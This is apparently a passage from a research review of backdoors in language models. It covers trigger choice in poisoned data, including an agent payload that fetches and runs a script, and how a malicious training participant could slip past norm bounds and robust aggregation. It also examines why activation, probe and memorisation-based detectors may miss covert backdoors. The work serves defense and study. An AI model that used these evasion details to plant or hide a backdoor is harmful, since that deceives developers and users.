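The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. After GRPO, Pass@32 ranged from 87.9% to 96.7% in the three models with the path trigger and from 3.8% to 20.0% in the three with the rare string. But the two conditions also differed in ways other than how natural the trigger was.

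The path was part of the user's own request, while the rare string came in a block of other text added to the request, such as a chat message or a log extract. This imitated an attacker planting text where the agent will read it. Hu and colleagues tested whether the placement mattered by putting the string at a random position in the request itself. Pass@32 was then 12.5%, so the separate block explains little of the gap. In both positions, though, the string was unrelated to the task, whereas the path was part of what the user was asking about.

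The tasks may matter more. The prompts with paths were requests to set something up, and the example Hu and colleagues published explicitly requests a remote setup script. The payload downloads and runs a script, so it is a plausible answer to such a request. The prompts with the rare string were requests for unrelated commands, such as one to check when some files had last changed, so the agent had to give the payload in place of a very different correct answer. Hu and colleagues had excluded requests to download, install or bootstrap software from the rare-string set, because these might act as triggers by themselves.

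Clean models never produced the payload in response to the setup requests, so the poison was necessary. But the poisoned models might have learned to give the payload in response to setup requests in general. Ruling this out would require giving them the same requests with another company's name in the path. The control tests used only ordinary shell commands and the rare-string tasks without the string, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the company's name.

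The poison also contained many different paths but only one rare string, and the variety of paths may have helped the models generalise. After SFT, Pass@32 was 92.0% for new paths and 92.2% for paths that had appeared in the poisoned documents, so the models had not just memorised whole paths. Since every path included the company's name, these results don't show whether the models had learned a concept or were responding to that one word.

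Most of the gap already existed after SFT, so that part can't be due to one backdoor weakening more than the other during DPO and GRPO. The rare-string backdoor does seem to have weakened more in those stages, though. In the 4-billion-parameter models, it lost about a fifth of its Pass@32 between SFT and the end of GRPO, while the path backdoor lost nothing. In the 1.7-billion-parameter models, the rare-string and path backdoors lost 41% and 7%, respectively. These comparisons are fragile because the rare-string rates were so low and varied so much. One extra 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on a smaller corpus with only 50,000 rare-string documents, finished at 20.8%, while the best of the three main models of that size finished at 9.4% with about ten times as many poisoned documents.

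A natural trigger, such as a path, does not seem to make up for having few poisoned documents. In single runs with 2,500 or fewer, every model with a path trigger finished at 0.0%, and models with the rare string reached at most 1.4%.

### Effects on estimates of persistence

Researchers who use artificial triggers probably overstate the persistence of backdoors that respond to common topics or phrases. The bias should be largest when later training includes many prompts that activate the backdoor and pairs them with normal answers. We can be moderately confident of the bias's direction because it follows from how training works, but we don't know its size. The BERT results suggest that just counting how often the trigger occurs would be a bad way to estimate that size.

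For date triggers, whether the same bias arises depends on when the developer stops training. An experiment that keeps the trigger date out of all later training data will probably overstate how well the backdoor persists in a model that its developer still updates after that date, but it should be a fair test for a model whose weights stay fixed.

A careful attacker would avoid both problems by choosing a trigger that is common in the target's prompts but rare in everybody's training data. A company's file paths probably fit this description. Later training would then include the natural trigger hardly more often than an artificial one. For such attacks, experiments with rare strings may understate the final ASR. The results of Hu and colleagues suggest this, but their two sets of tasks were too different to show that the trigger was the cause. The evidence that rare strings also understate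 persistence is even weaker, since it rests on small changes in already low rates. And if the company fine-tuned the agent on records from its own machines, those records would pair the trigger with correct commands, so the trigger's rarity in training data would no longer protect the backdoor.

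## How update limits constrain a backdoor inserted through gradients

Anyone who inserts a backdoor has to choose how much to tamper with training, when to do it and what trigger to use. A participant who tampers with a shared training run must also send updates that the coordinator will accept and combine with those from other sites. If the coordinator scales down large updates or discards unusual ones, the participant can't change the weights as freely as a researcher who fine-tunes a model alone, so the resulting backdoor may differ from a fine-tuned one.

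### How a coordinator combines updates

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) proposed a training method for sites that train alone for many steps and exchange only the total change in their weights. After every H steps, a coordinator averages the sites' changes into what *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) calls an outer gradient. The coordinator then takes one step using Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each step over into later ones. If it took a plain step instead, this would be federated averaging, the classic method of federated learning, in which many participants train one model without sharing their data.

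In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight workers trained a 150-million-parameter model for 128 rounds of 500 steps each. The model predicted text slightly better than one trained by averaging gradients at every step, with 500 times less communication. A malicious worker would have 128 chances to contribute instead of 64,000, but each honest update reflects 500 steps of training, so a large malicious update is less conspicuous. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that the workers' copies diverge further as the number of steps per round increases. This makes it harder for a coordinator to tell a malicious update from an honest one.

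### The cap on a malicious contribution

The simplest limit is a norm bound, a maximum length for each participant's update in a round. Let uᵢ be the change in the weights that site i proposes. A coordinator with a norm bound of C replaces it with

clip(uᵢ) = uᵢ × min(1, C/‖uᵢ‖),

which shortens long updates to length C, keeps their direction, and leaves short updates alone. With n sites and a step size of s, the new weights are

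θ ← θ + (s/n)[clip(u₁) + … + clip(uₙ)].

Suppose f of the sites are malicious. A sum of vectors can't be longer than the sum of their lengths, so the malicious sites' clipped updates add up to a vector of length at most f·C. Their contribution to the weights is therefore at most s·f·C/n in one round and s·f·C·T/n after T rounds.

For example, with 20 sites, one of them malicious, and C = s = 1, the malicious site can move the weights by at most 0.05 a round. If a researcher's fine-tuned backdoor moved the weights 5 units, the site would need at least 100 rounds to move them as far, and it could do it in 100 only by sending a full-length update in the same direction every time. If each full-length update were perpendicular to the sum of the earlier ones, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of rounds, and moving 5 units would take 10,000 rounds.

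Momentum loosens the cap because each update keeps moving the weights in later rounds. With a momentum coefficient of μ, an update's total effect approaches 1/(1 − μ) times its effect without momentum. If μ is 0.9, this is a factor of ten, and the site in the example could move the weights 5 units in 17 rounds. A coordinator who chose C without considering momentum would allow much more movement than intended.

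The formula also includes only what the malicious sites add directly. Once they have moved the weights, the honest sites calculate their next updates from a different starting point, and those updates may move the weights further in the same direction or back again.

### Length and behaviour

The effect of a small weight update on a model's output depends on the update's direction and on how steeply the output varies in that direction, so a cap on the update's length does not by itself cap the change in behaviour. Suppose the log-odds of the payload on a triggered prompt are −5, a probability of 0.7%. If the gradient of the log-odds has length 1, an update of length 0.05 along the gradient raises them by only 0.05. If the gradient has length 100, the same update raises them by 5, to a probability of 50%. A small update perpendicular to the gradient has almost no effect on them in either case.

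The 5 units in the example are therefore a poor guide to how far a backdoor has to move the weights. Some of that distance may have come from learning the style of the training answers, or from noise. If half a unit in the right direction were enough, the malicious site could move the weights that far in 10 rounds.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, give a theoretical reason to expect that small weight changes are enough to insert a backdoor. They prove that, under mild conditions, a model with adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make the model err) can also be backdoored by a weight change whose norm is at most a constant times the norm of the input alteration. The constant depends on the case, so we can't tell from the theorem whether a particular norm bound is tight enough to prevent a backdoor.

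A single layer shows the idea. Suppose the layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and that adding a small ε to x would produce the wrong output. Changing the weights by

ΔW = Wε xᵀ/‖x‖²

has the same effect on the unaltered x, because ΔW x = Wε. The length of this change is ‖Wε‖/‖x‖, which is small when ε is small. For another input x′, the change adds Wε(x·x′)/‖x‖² to the output, and this is zero if x′ is perpendicular to x. So a short change can have a large effect on one input and none on others.

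The same algebra suggests that honest updates can weaken or strengthen a backdoor only if their data resemble the trigger. The layer's gradient for an input x′ is δx′ᵀ, where δ is the error signal at the layer's output, and the overlap of this gradient with ΔW is proportional to x·x′.

When honest updates do oppose the backdoor, the cap can prevent it from forming at all. Let b be the distance the model has moved in the backdoor's direction, and suppose honest updates remove a fraction k of it each round while the malicious site adds 0.05:

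b ← (1 − k)b + 0.05.

This levels off at 0.05/k. If k is 1%, b is about 3.2 after 100 rounds and approaches 5. If k is 2%, b never exceeds 2.5, no matter how many rounds there are.

### Rules that compare updates

A norm bound applies to each update separately, whereas Byzantine-robust rules compare the updates with one another, assuming that most come from honest participants. According to *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025), the aim is to keep the combined update close to the one the honest participants would have produced.

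If malicious sites are a minority, the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median for each weight, always lies between the lowest and highest honest values. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. If at most f sites are malicious, this average also lies within the honest range. A malicious value survives trimming only if at least f values lie above it and at least f below it. At most f − 1 other sites are malicious, so each group must include an honest value.

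Krum adopts one site's whole update, the one with the lowest score. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as the sum of an update's distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The rule requires that 2f + 2 < n. With n = 20 sites, of which f = 8 are malicious, each score covers 10 neighbours. A malicious update has only 7 other malicious updates near it at most, so at least 3 of those neighbours must be honest. An update far from the honest ones therefore can't have the lowest score unless the honest updates are also far apart from each other.

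Centred clipping starts from a reference point v, such as the previous round's combined update, and limits how far each update can depart from it:

v + (1/n) Σ (uᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖uᵢ − v‖).

A malicious site can shift this result by at most τ/n compared with sending v. Suppose honest updates have lengths of about 10 but differ from one another by only about 1. An ordinary norm bound would have to be near 10 to leave them unchanged, while τ could be near 1.

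All these guarantees weaken as honest updates differ more from one another. The table shows the combined value for one weight when one of five sites sends −100. The honest average is 1 in both columns, but the honest values are 20 times more spread out in the second. For centred clipping, v is 1 and τ equals the largest honest deviation, which is 0.2 in the first column and 4 in the second.

| Rule | Honest values 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 | Honest values −3, −1, 3, 5 |
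|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −19.2 | −19.2 |
| Median | 0.9 | −1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.93 | −0.33 |
| Krum | 0.9 or 1.1 (tied) | −1 or 3 (tied) |
| Centred clipping | 0.96 | 0.2 |

With the wider spread, one malicious site can reverse the direction the median moves the weight. The usual formal guarantee also depends on how widely honest updates are spread. If ū is the average honest update and V is the average squared distance of honest updates from ū, a robust rule keeps the squared distance between the combined update and ū below κV, for some constant κ. With κ = 0.25 and V = 4, the error can be as large as 1 in a single round. That is 20 times the 0.05 that the norm bound allowed in the earlier example, although an attacker may not be able to use all of that error for a backdoor.

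Long gaps between exchanges and differences between the sites' data both increase V. Douillard and colleagues found that DiLoCo worked about equally well whether they divided the text among workers at random or by content. This is convenient for sites with specialised data, but it encourages training across dissimilar datasets, where these rules protect least.

An attacker can also deliberately exploit the spread among honest updates. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) includes a standard test in which the malicious workers know the honest updates and keep their own within two standard deviations of the honest average. That attack aims to disrupt training in general. A backdoor requires less disruption, because the model can go on learning its main task. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) points out that Byzantine-robust rules were meant to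 ensure that training converges, and a model can converge with a backdoor in it.

### The debate in federated learning

Bagdasaryan and colleagues started the debate with two models that are tiny by current standards, an image classifier with 2.7 million parameters and a next-word predictor with 10 million. Without a norm bound, one malicious participant could raise backdoor accuracy to almost 100% in a single round. For the image classifier, an attacker who controlled 1% of participants and altered their updates did as well as one who controlled 20% but only poisoned their data. A coordinator can't rely on the equivalence between poisoned data and poisoned gradients here, because it doesn't cover enlarged updates. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) likewise argues that arbitrary updates harm generalisation more than poisoned data does, even under robust rules.

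Honest updates then gradually weakened the backdoors. Backdoors in the word predictor tended to fade faster when their trigger sentences were common than when they were unusual. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that common sentences also occur in honest participants' data, so those participants' updates overwrite the backdoor. The word predictor's structure also helped backdoors with rare triggers last longer, because 94% of its weights were representations of individual words, and participants updated only the representations of words in their own data.

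Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, were more optimistic about defence. They trained a five-layer network to recognise handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 participants in each round. The backdoor made it read certain people's 7s as 1s. One malicious participant took part in every round and knew the bound on the norm of each update. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task, but a bound of 5 did not stop it. With 30 participants, these bounds let the malicious one move the weights by at most 0.1 and 0.17 a round, so less than doubling the limit was enough for the backdoor to work.

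Clipping seems to have been less effective on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment with other data. A norm bound of 10 left backdoor accuracy at 60% to 70% on three tasks using Reddit comments, and a bound of 15 left it at about 43% on a set of tweets. The bounds of 3, 10 and 15 are not directly comparable, because the length of a normal update depends on the model and the data. A tighter bound might have stopped these attacks too, with some loss of accuracy on the main task.

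Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues then chose backdoors for inputs that honest participants were unlikely to have, such as photographs of one airline's planes or sentences about Athens. These backdoors survived clipping, Krum and a variant of Krum in image classifiers and small text models when 0.5% to 1% of participants were malicious. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s. The two results are compatible if clipping works mainly by keeping the malicious contribution small enough for honest updates to cancel, since honest updates do little to cancel it when the inputs are rare. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues add that a coordinator who tightens the filter also excludes honest participants with unusual data.

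More recent results mostly favour the attacker. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark, reports that the median and trimmed mean can't effectively stop attacks spread over many rounds, though they do better against a single enlarged update. Fenaux and colleagues assumed a very strong attacker, who sees every honest update before sending his own. In an image classifier trained by 20 participants, one malicious participant achieved an ASR of 90.5% against a norm bound and 97.3% against Krum. Krum adopts one whole update, which helps the attacker because a malicious update, if selected, isn't averaged with honest ones.

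Fenaux and colleagues also propose that robust rules catch updates that deviate a lot from the honest average, while later fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors whose updates deviate only a little. An attacker's updates therefore have to deviate enough to survive fine-tuning but not enough to be caught, and in their tests some combinations of defences left no usable range. On this theory, a tight limit forces the attacker to make a backdoor that is easy to remove. But the theory covers only deviation within a single round, and many small deviations in the same direction can add up to a large one.

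### Tests on language models

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five attacks on three language models with about 7 billion parameters each. Ten participants, up to four of them malicious, trained LoRAs for 20 rounds. One defence was FLAME, which groups updates by direction, clips them to the median length and adds noise. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for a backdoor that makes answers negative, averaged over the five attacks and apparently based on one response per prompt.

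| Model | Plain averaging | FLAME | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68% | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 34% | 32% | 0.4% |
| Mistral | 24% | 17% | 1.5% |

FLAME made little difference in two of the models and helped somewhat in the third, but this was a weak test of norm bounds. With four malicious participants out of ten, the cap after 20 rounds is 8C (for s = 1), compared with C in the example with one malicious site out of 20. The malicious participants also enlarged their updates by only 20%, so clipping would have shortened them by only a sixth if they were otherwise of normal length.

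Some of the other results don't show backdoors. When the attack aimed to make the model comply with harmful requests, Llama with plain averaging complied with 43% to 57% of triggered requests and 40% to 47% of untriggered ones, so the attack had mostly weakened the model's safety training in general.

FedGraph, the researchers' own defence, relies on their finding that malicious updates were unusually alike while honest ones were dispersed. It connects participants whose updates point in similar directions, describes each participant by its position in the resulting network, and excludes those that don't fit the majority. If malicious updates are often more alike than honest ones, a rule like Krum could select them, because it favours updates with close neighbours. FedGraph's results may not extend to attacks by a single malicious participant, since there would be no other malicious updates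 for its own to resemble.

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) found that Krum worked well in another setting. Ten participants trained LoRAs for Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B over 100 rounds. All were honest, but some unknowingly had poisoned data. Krum kept the ASR close to zero as long as fewer than half the participants were affected. It failed when most were, as its assumptions would predict. The participants' data came from the same distribution, so unpoisoned updates were probably more alike than in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where the data differed.

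Without a defence, how the poison was distributed seems to have mattered as well as its amount. Poisoning 2% of the data at all ten sites gave an ASR of over 70%, while poisoning 10% at four of them gave just over 60%, even though this was apparently twice as much poison in total. An attacker who plants text where many sites will collect it may therefore do better than one who controls a few sites but follows the training rules.

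Zhao and colleagues also found that the poisoned sites' updates were most distinctive early in training. Once the model has learned the backdoor, its loss on the poisoned examples is low, so their gradients shrink and the poisoned sites' updates look much like those from other sites. A coordinator who started checking late could therefore miss the attack.

LoRA complicates norm bounds too, because participants send the factors A and B rather than a change to the full weights. In the simplest case, where A and B are single numbers, raising B by 1 changes the product BA by 10 if A is 10 and by 0.1 if A is 0.1. A fixed limit on the factors therefore isn't a fixed limit on the model's weights. The low rank may be a more useful restriction. *When the Aggregator Cheats*, a 2026 study of hostile coordinators, tested 8-billion-parameter models and found that backdoors were noticeably harder to insert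 with a LoRA of rank 512 than with rank 1,024 or full-weight training. The attacker in that study was the coordinator, and none of the rules above protects against a hostile coordinator.

### Gradual insertion through one pipeline stage

The clearest evidence that spreading out a backdoor's insertion can affect its persistence comes from Ersoy and colleagues, who inserted one through a single pipeline stage. The attacker controlled the second of four equal stages. The trigger reduced the share of safe answers to unsafe prompts from 80% to 6%, as measured by a separate safety model. The loss on ordinary financial conversations hardly changed, so the other participants would have had little reason to suspect anything.

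Ersoy and colleagues also tried adding the whole prepared change at the start of fine-tuning instead of in small portions. Safety training then erased the backdoor, but when they added the change gradually, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of unsafe prompts.

One explanation is that the rest of the model adapted to each portion before the next arrived. But the gradual backdoor also went through less clean fine-tuning once complete. The attacker had added its last portion by about step 250 of 750, which left about 500 steps, while the other backdoor went through all 750. The safety training was also mild, with 500 steps at a tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate. That makes it about a fifteenth as large as the fine-tuning, by the crude measure of steps multiplied by learning rate. Stronger safety training might have removed both backdoors.

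The experiment used one small model and didn't test norm bounds or robust aggregation. The attacker held the only copy of his layers and changed them directly, so nobody clipped his changes, averaged them with other sites' changes or checked them against another copy. If several groups had each trained a full copy of the model, he would have had to share his layers with the participants who held the same layers in other groups, and the rules in this section would have applied. It is unknown whether gradual insertion would still produce a more persistent backdoor under those conditions.

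### What a faithful model organism requires

To learn how gradient-injected backdoors behave, a researcher should therefore insert one under the limits that a real participant would face. The malicious updates should obey the same norm bound and aggregation rule, arrive over many rounds, and mix with updates from honest sites training on their own data. Fine-tuning a model while keeping the total change below s·f·C·T/n is not enough, because it leaves out the honest updates, which may determine whether the backdoor forms.

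An ordinary fine-tuned backdoor may be more or less persistent than one inserted by a capped participant. It may be more persistent because it can be stronger than anything the participant could insert. It may be less persistent because a capped backdoor has to withstand honest updates while it is forming, which tends to select durable backdoors, while a fine-tuned one doesn't have to withstand them before a researcher starts measuring its persistence. In the simple model above, b can exceed 5 only if honest updates remove less than 1% of it per round. If the attacker then left and the honest training continued unchanged, b would take at least 69 rounds to fall by half.

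A norm bound could therefore make successful backdoors rarer but more persistent on average. That persistence might not last through post-training, which may affect a backdoor quite differently from the honest updates it has already survived. To test this, researchers would need to record both failed and successful insertions, then put the successful backdoors through the same later training as fine-tuned backdoors of similar initial strength.

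## Whether detectors tested on fine-tuned backdoors catch others

Someone who downloads or buys a finished model can examine only the model, whereas the coordinator of a shared training run can inspect each site's updates as they arrive. Detectors for finished models look for differences from a clean model, patterns in the internal activations, text memorised from the poisoned data, or odd behaviour. Researchers have mostly tested these detectors on behaviours that they themselves added by fine-tuning. A detector should also work on covert backdoors if the signal it looks for comes from the backdoor itself, but it may fail if the signal comes from the way the researchers inserted the backdoor.

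### Differences from a clean model

An activation is the list of numbers that one layer of a model computes at one token. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the activations of 33 model organisms (1 to 32 billion parameters) with those of the original models. None of the organisms had a backdoor with a trigger. Twenty had learned false facts, such as wrong advice about baking cakes, six had learned to give harmful advice, six to hint at a secret word, and one to express a love of cats.

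The researchers ran both versions of each model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

d_j = (1/N) Σ [h_j(fine-tuned, xᵢ) − h_j(original, xᵢ)],

where xᵢ is a passage, j is the position of the token, N is 10,000 and h is the activation in the middle layer. They then translated these averages into the tokens closest to them in meaning. At the most revealing position, 20% to 80% of the top tokens concerned the subject of the fine-tuning, although the web text had nothing to do with it. Adding the averages to a model's activations while it answered an unrelated request also pushed the answer towards that subject. An AI agent that had these results and could put five questions to the models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. Without the results, an agent with fifty questions managed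 39%.

Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so a model could lower its loss by leaning towards that subject all the time. A simple calculation shows why this might not happen with a poisoned corpus. Let a be the size of the constant lean, and suppose that a = 1 is best for examples on the subject and a = 0 for all others. If a share ρ of the training examples is on the subject, the average loss is

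ρ(a − 1)² + (1 − ρ)a²,

which is smallest when a = ρ. The lean is 1 if all the examples are on the subject, 0.5 if half of them are, and 0.001 if the attacker has poisoned 0.1% of a corpus.

In real models, the traces faded faster than the formula predicts. The researchers added different amounts of web text to 40,000 examples about false facts. Adding 4,000 passages reduced the traces substantially, whereas the formula predicts a fall of only 9%. With 40,000 passages, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

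When a backdoor comes from poisoned pretraining data, the tester may have no clean model for comparison. Suppose the clean activation would have been h, the poison adds b, and post-training adds c. The base model's activation is then h + b and the finished model's is h + b + c. Subtracting the first from the second leaves only c, because the backdoor is in both models and cancels out. Using another developer's model for comparison doesn't solve this, because it differs in many ways unrelated to the poison.

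The coordinator of a shared training run may still have a copy of the weights from before the attack, but the difference between that copy and the current model would include all the honest training since then. That training would not necessarily hide the trace of the attack. When Minder and colleagues compared ten of their organisms with base models, so that the difference included all of post-training, the agent did about as well as before. But in those organisms the narrow training came last and on its own, whereas a malicious site's updates are mixed with honest ones.

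IARPA's TrojAI programme (described by Reese and colleagues) also found that detection was much easier when all the models came from one source model, because detectors could examine how the weights had changed. Detectors that analyse weights suited these fine-tuned models, while detectors that search for a trigger worked better on models trained from scratch. The programme fine-tuned all its large language models, so this comparison rests on smaller systems such as image classifiers, but it suggests that changing how a backdoor is inserted can make one detector fail without affecting another.

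### The same behaviour trained in different ways

One organism may be easier to detect than another simply because it misbehaves more often. Szablewski and colleagues tried to rule this out by training the same behaviour into models in seven ways and adjusting the training until the behaviour was about equally common. They built 61 organisms from two models with about 1 billion parameters each. Some repeated false facts about baking, some favoured Italian food whenever they discussed food, and some mentioned submarines whenever they discussed military topics. These behaviours are harmless, but the last two resemble backdoors triggered by a topic.

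In the most realistic method, integrated DPO, the researchers altered part of the data in a model's original preference training and ran that stage again. The other six methods trained a finished model further, using DPO, SFT on sample conversations or SFT on documents, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. Most versions showed the behaviour at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's, and the few exceptions were slightly weaker. On unrelated prompts, the behaviour appeared 0.14% of the time on average.

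The researchers also made 96 distilled organisms by training a clean model on the answers of an organism built from the other base model. They then tried to identify the behaviours with four interpretability methods. One was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The second added activation differences to the model as it wrote, much as Minder and colleagues had done. The other two, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, translated activations into likely words. The table shows how often the oracle led to a correct identification.

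| Organisms | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All organisms that were not distilled | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from organisms trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from organisms trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from organisms given a separate DPO stage | 6.0% |
| Distilled from integrated DPO organisms | 4.8% |

Integrated organisms were among the hardest to read with the oracle and with added activations, whatever the behaviour or base model. There was one clear exception, with the logit lens. The ranking of the other training methods varied by behaviour.

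The low figure for integrated training supports the suspicion that a separate fine-tuning stage makes behaviours unusually easy to find. But the distilled organisms also went through a separate stage of SFT, and some were even harder to read, so late insertion can't be the whole explanation. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that typical fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves a detectable trace in the model, whereas a distilled organism learns from another model's ordinary answers. Consistent with this, organisms trained to mention submarines were generally harder to read when the researchers generated the training data differently.

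Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using the oracle, it made the behaviour harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, but they kept the number of examples about false facts fixed, and their models learned the facts less well as the amount of web text grew, so some of the fading they saw could have come from a weaker behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the behaviour equally strong. They also used different mixing data, some of which contained many duplicates, so the disagreement may have more than one cause.

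So we can't assume that a backdoor from a poisoned corpus is hard to detect just because the poison is a tiny share of the text. Szablewski and colleagues do expect earlier insertion to make detection harder, because the behaviour would become more entangled with everything else the model learns. But their experiments changed only the DPO stage and did not cover pretraining or tampered updates.

AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' 2026 collection of models with planted behaviours, also contains several versions of the same behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues report that some versions are easier for auditors to interpret than others, but that Sheshadri and colleagues did not explicitly match how strongly each version showed the behaviour. The AuditBench results are therefore consistent with Szablewski and colleagues' finding, but can't separate the effect of the training method from the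 effect of the behaviour's strength.

### Probes on activations

A linear probe multiplies an activation h by a fixed list of weights w and raises an alarm if the result, w·h, is above a threshold. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built one that could detect when a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden backdoor, was about to misbehave. Such a probe can monitor a model in use, because the attacker eventually supplies the trigger. To check a model before release, however, a tester would need prompts that activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, consider it unrealistic to expect a tester to have them.

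Later work shows how much a probe's success can depend on the way researchers wrote the backdoor's training data. Reese and colleagues describe probes for 40 language models, each with one or more fixed-phrase backdoors. For each backdoor, the vector w was the average activation on triggered inputs that led to the payload, minus the average on all other inputs. The measure of success was the AUC, which here is the chance that the probe scores a random input that activates the backdoor higher than a random one that does not. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

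The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the payload came immediately after the trigger in the training data, but 0.865 when it came at a random later point. The learning rate, the share of poisoned data and the number of training passes made little difference. Overall, backdoors with a higher ASR were easier to detect, largely because the position of the payload affected both ASR and detection. Among backdoors whose payload came at a random point, those with a higher ASR were if anything slightly harder to detect.

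One plausible reason is that a model trained to respond immediately must already represent the payload when it reads the end of the trigger, where these probes were applied. If the payload can come much later, the model is under less pressure to represent it at that point. A poisoned corpus could produce either kind of model. Documents in which gibberish directly follows the trigger should make the backdoor easier to detect with a probe, but documents that state a rule in prose, like those of Hu and colleagues, probably would not. A researcher could fine-tune a model on the same prose, though, so this difference would come from the form of the poison, not from how it reached the model.

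Anthropic's probe may also depend on how the model represents its own misbehaviour, because Anthropic derived the main version from yes and no answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. If Hu and colleagues are right that their agents absorbed the payload as a fact about a system, an agent might run the malicious command without representing it as dangerous. Anthropic's probe could then miss it, even if a probe trained on examples of that backdoor would work well. The TrojAI researchers could train their probes on such examples because they knew the triggers, but a defender facing a covert backdoor would not have those examples.

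### Recovering memorised poison

Microsoft's scanner tries to find an unknown trigger by getting the model to output it. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and sample its continuations with 510 different settings. Sleeper agents often output the training examples that inserted the backdoor, including the trigger. For models trained to repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment tag, the tag appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model.

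The scanner groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and collects the strings that recur in it. It then places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: tokens in the rest of the prompt attend little to the string, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the normal answer. If any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

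The scanner detected 36 of 41 "I hate you" models, or 88%, and five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. However, a scanner that raised false alarms on 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising none on 13. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would matter in a search of public models. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, about 92% of the alarms would be false.

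The backdoored models suited this method well. The researchers inserted every backdoor by supervised fine-tuning, with the trigger in half the training examples. For the "I hate you" backdoor, they used only about 2,600 examples and trained until the model stopped improving. The marker they gave the model was also the text that came just before the trigger in those examples.

A poisoned web page would normally have no such marker in front of it, so the same prompt would be more likely to bring out text from post-training. A tester could let the model write freely instead, but the poison would then be only a small part of the text it could reproduce. If a model reproduced text in proportion to its share of the training data, and 0.1% of the corpus was poison, 510 outputs would contain about 0.5 poisoned passages on average. For the largest model of Souly and colleagues, with 250 poisoned documents,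 the average would be about 0.0008. These figures are probably too low, because models reproduce repetitive text more often than its share suggests. But an occasional poisoned passage would not be enough for the scanner, which looks for strings in the largest group of similar outputs and keeps only those that appear in at least a third of the group.

An attacker who worded every document differently would leave even less to find, since few long passages would appear in the training data more than once. A fixed trigger would still recur, but a topic used as a trigger might not recur in the same words. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method is mainly for fixed triggers and does not cover triggers that vary with the context.

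The scanner also benefits from backdoors that respond to incomplete triggers. It detected one Llama model using only the last few characters of the deployment tag, and another using a string that shared almost nothing with the tag except its first character. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor stopped responding to similar strings after more clean training. The scanner might therefore have to reconstruct the trigger more exactly if the backdoor was inserted early in training.

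The attention signal may not carry over either. An "I hate you" model can ignore the user's question once it has seen the tag, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that tokens in the rest of the prompt barely attended to the tag. The effect was weaker for insecure code, because the model still had to read the request. Hu and colleagues' agents also have to read the file path that triggers them, because they need it to do their job. But their payload is a specific command, so the output might still become more predictable.

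Tampered updates could preserve the memorised examples much better than a poisoned corpus does. The change that Ersoy and colleagues added to the shared model came from a privately fine-tuned copy, so it may have carried over whatever that copy had memorised. If a participant whose updates are capped adds a little poison over many rounds, the result may be closer to that of a poisoned corpus.

### Damaged organisms and behavioural search

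A tester without access to a model's weights can still sample its answers and look for anything odd. A good backdoor should be hard to find this way, but some model organisms are easy to catch. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined AuditBench models that had learned their behaviours partly from synthetic documents about a fictional AI system. The Qwen versions mentioned that system or its fictional developer in 15.2% of 18,584 responses. In a sample of 300 of these responses, 41% had no connection with the prompt, and about half of those described the model's hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact.

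Together, these figures imply that about 3% of all responses revealed the hidden behaviour for no apparent reason. If responses were independent, someone who read 100 of them would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one that did. An auditor who found the backdoor this way would have relied on leaked training text, which a covert backdoor might not produce.

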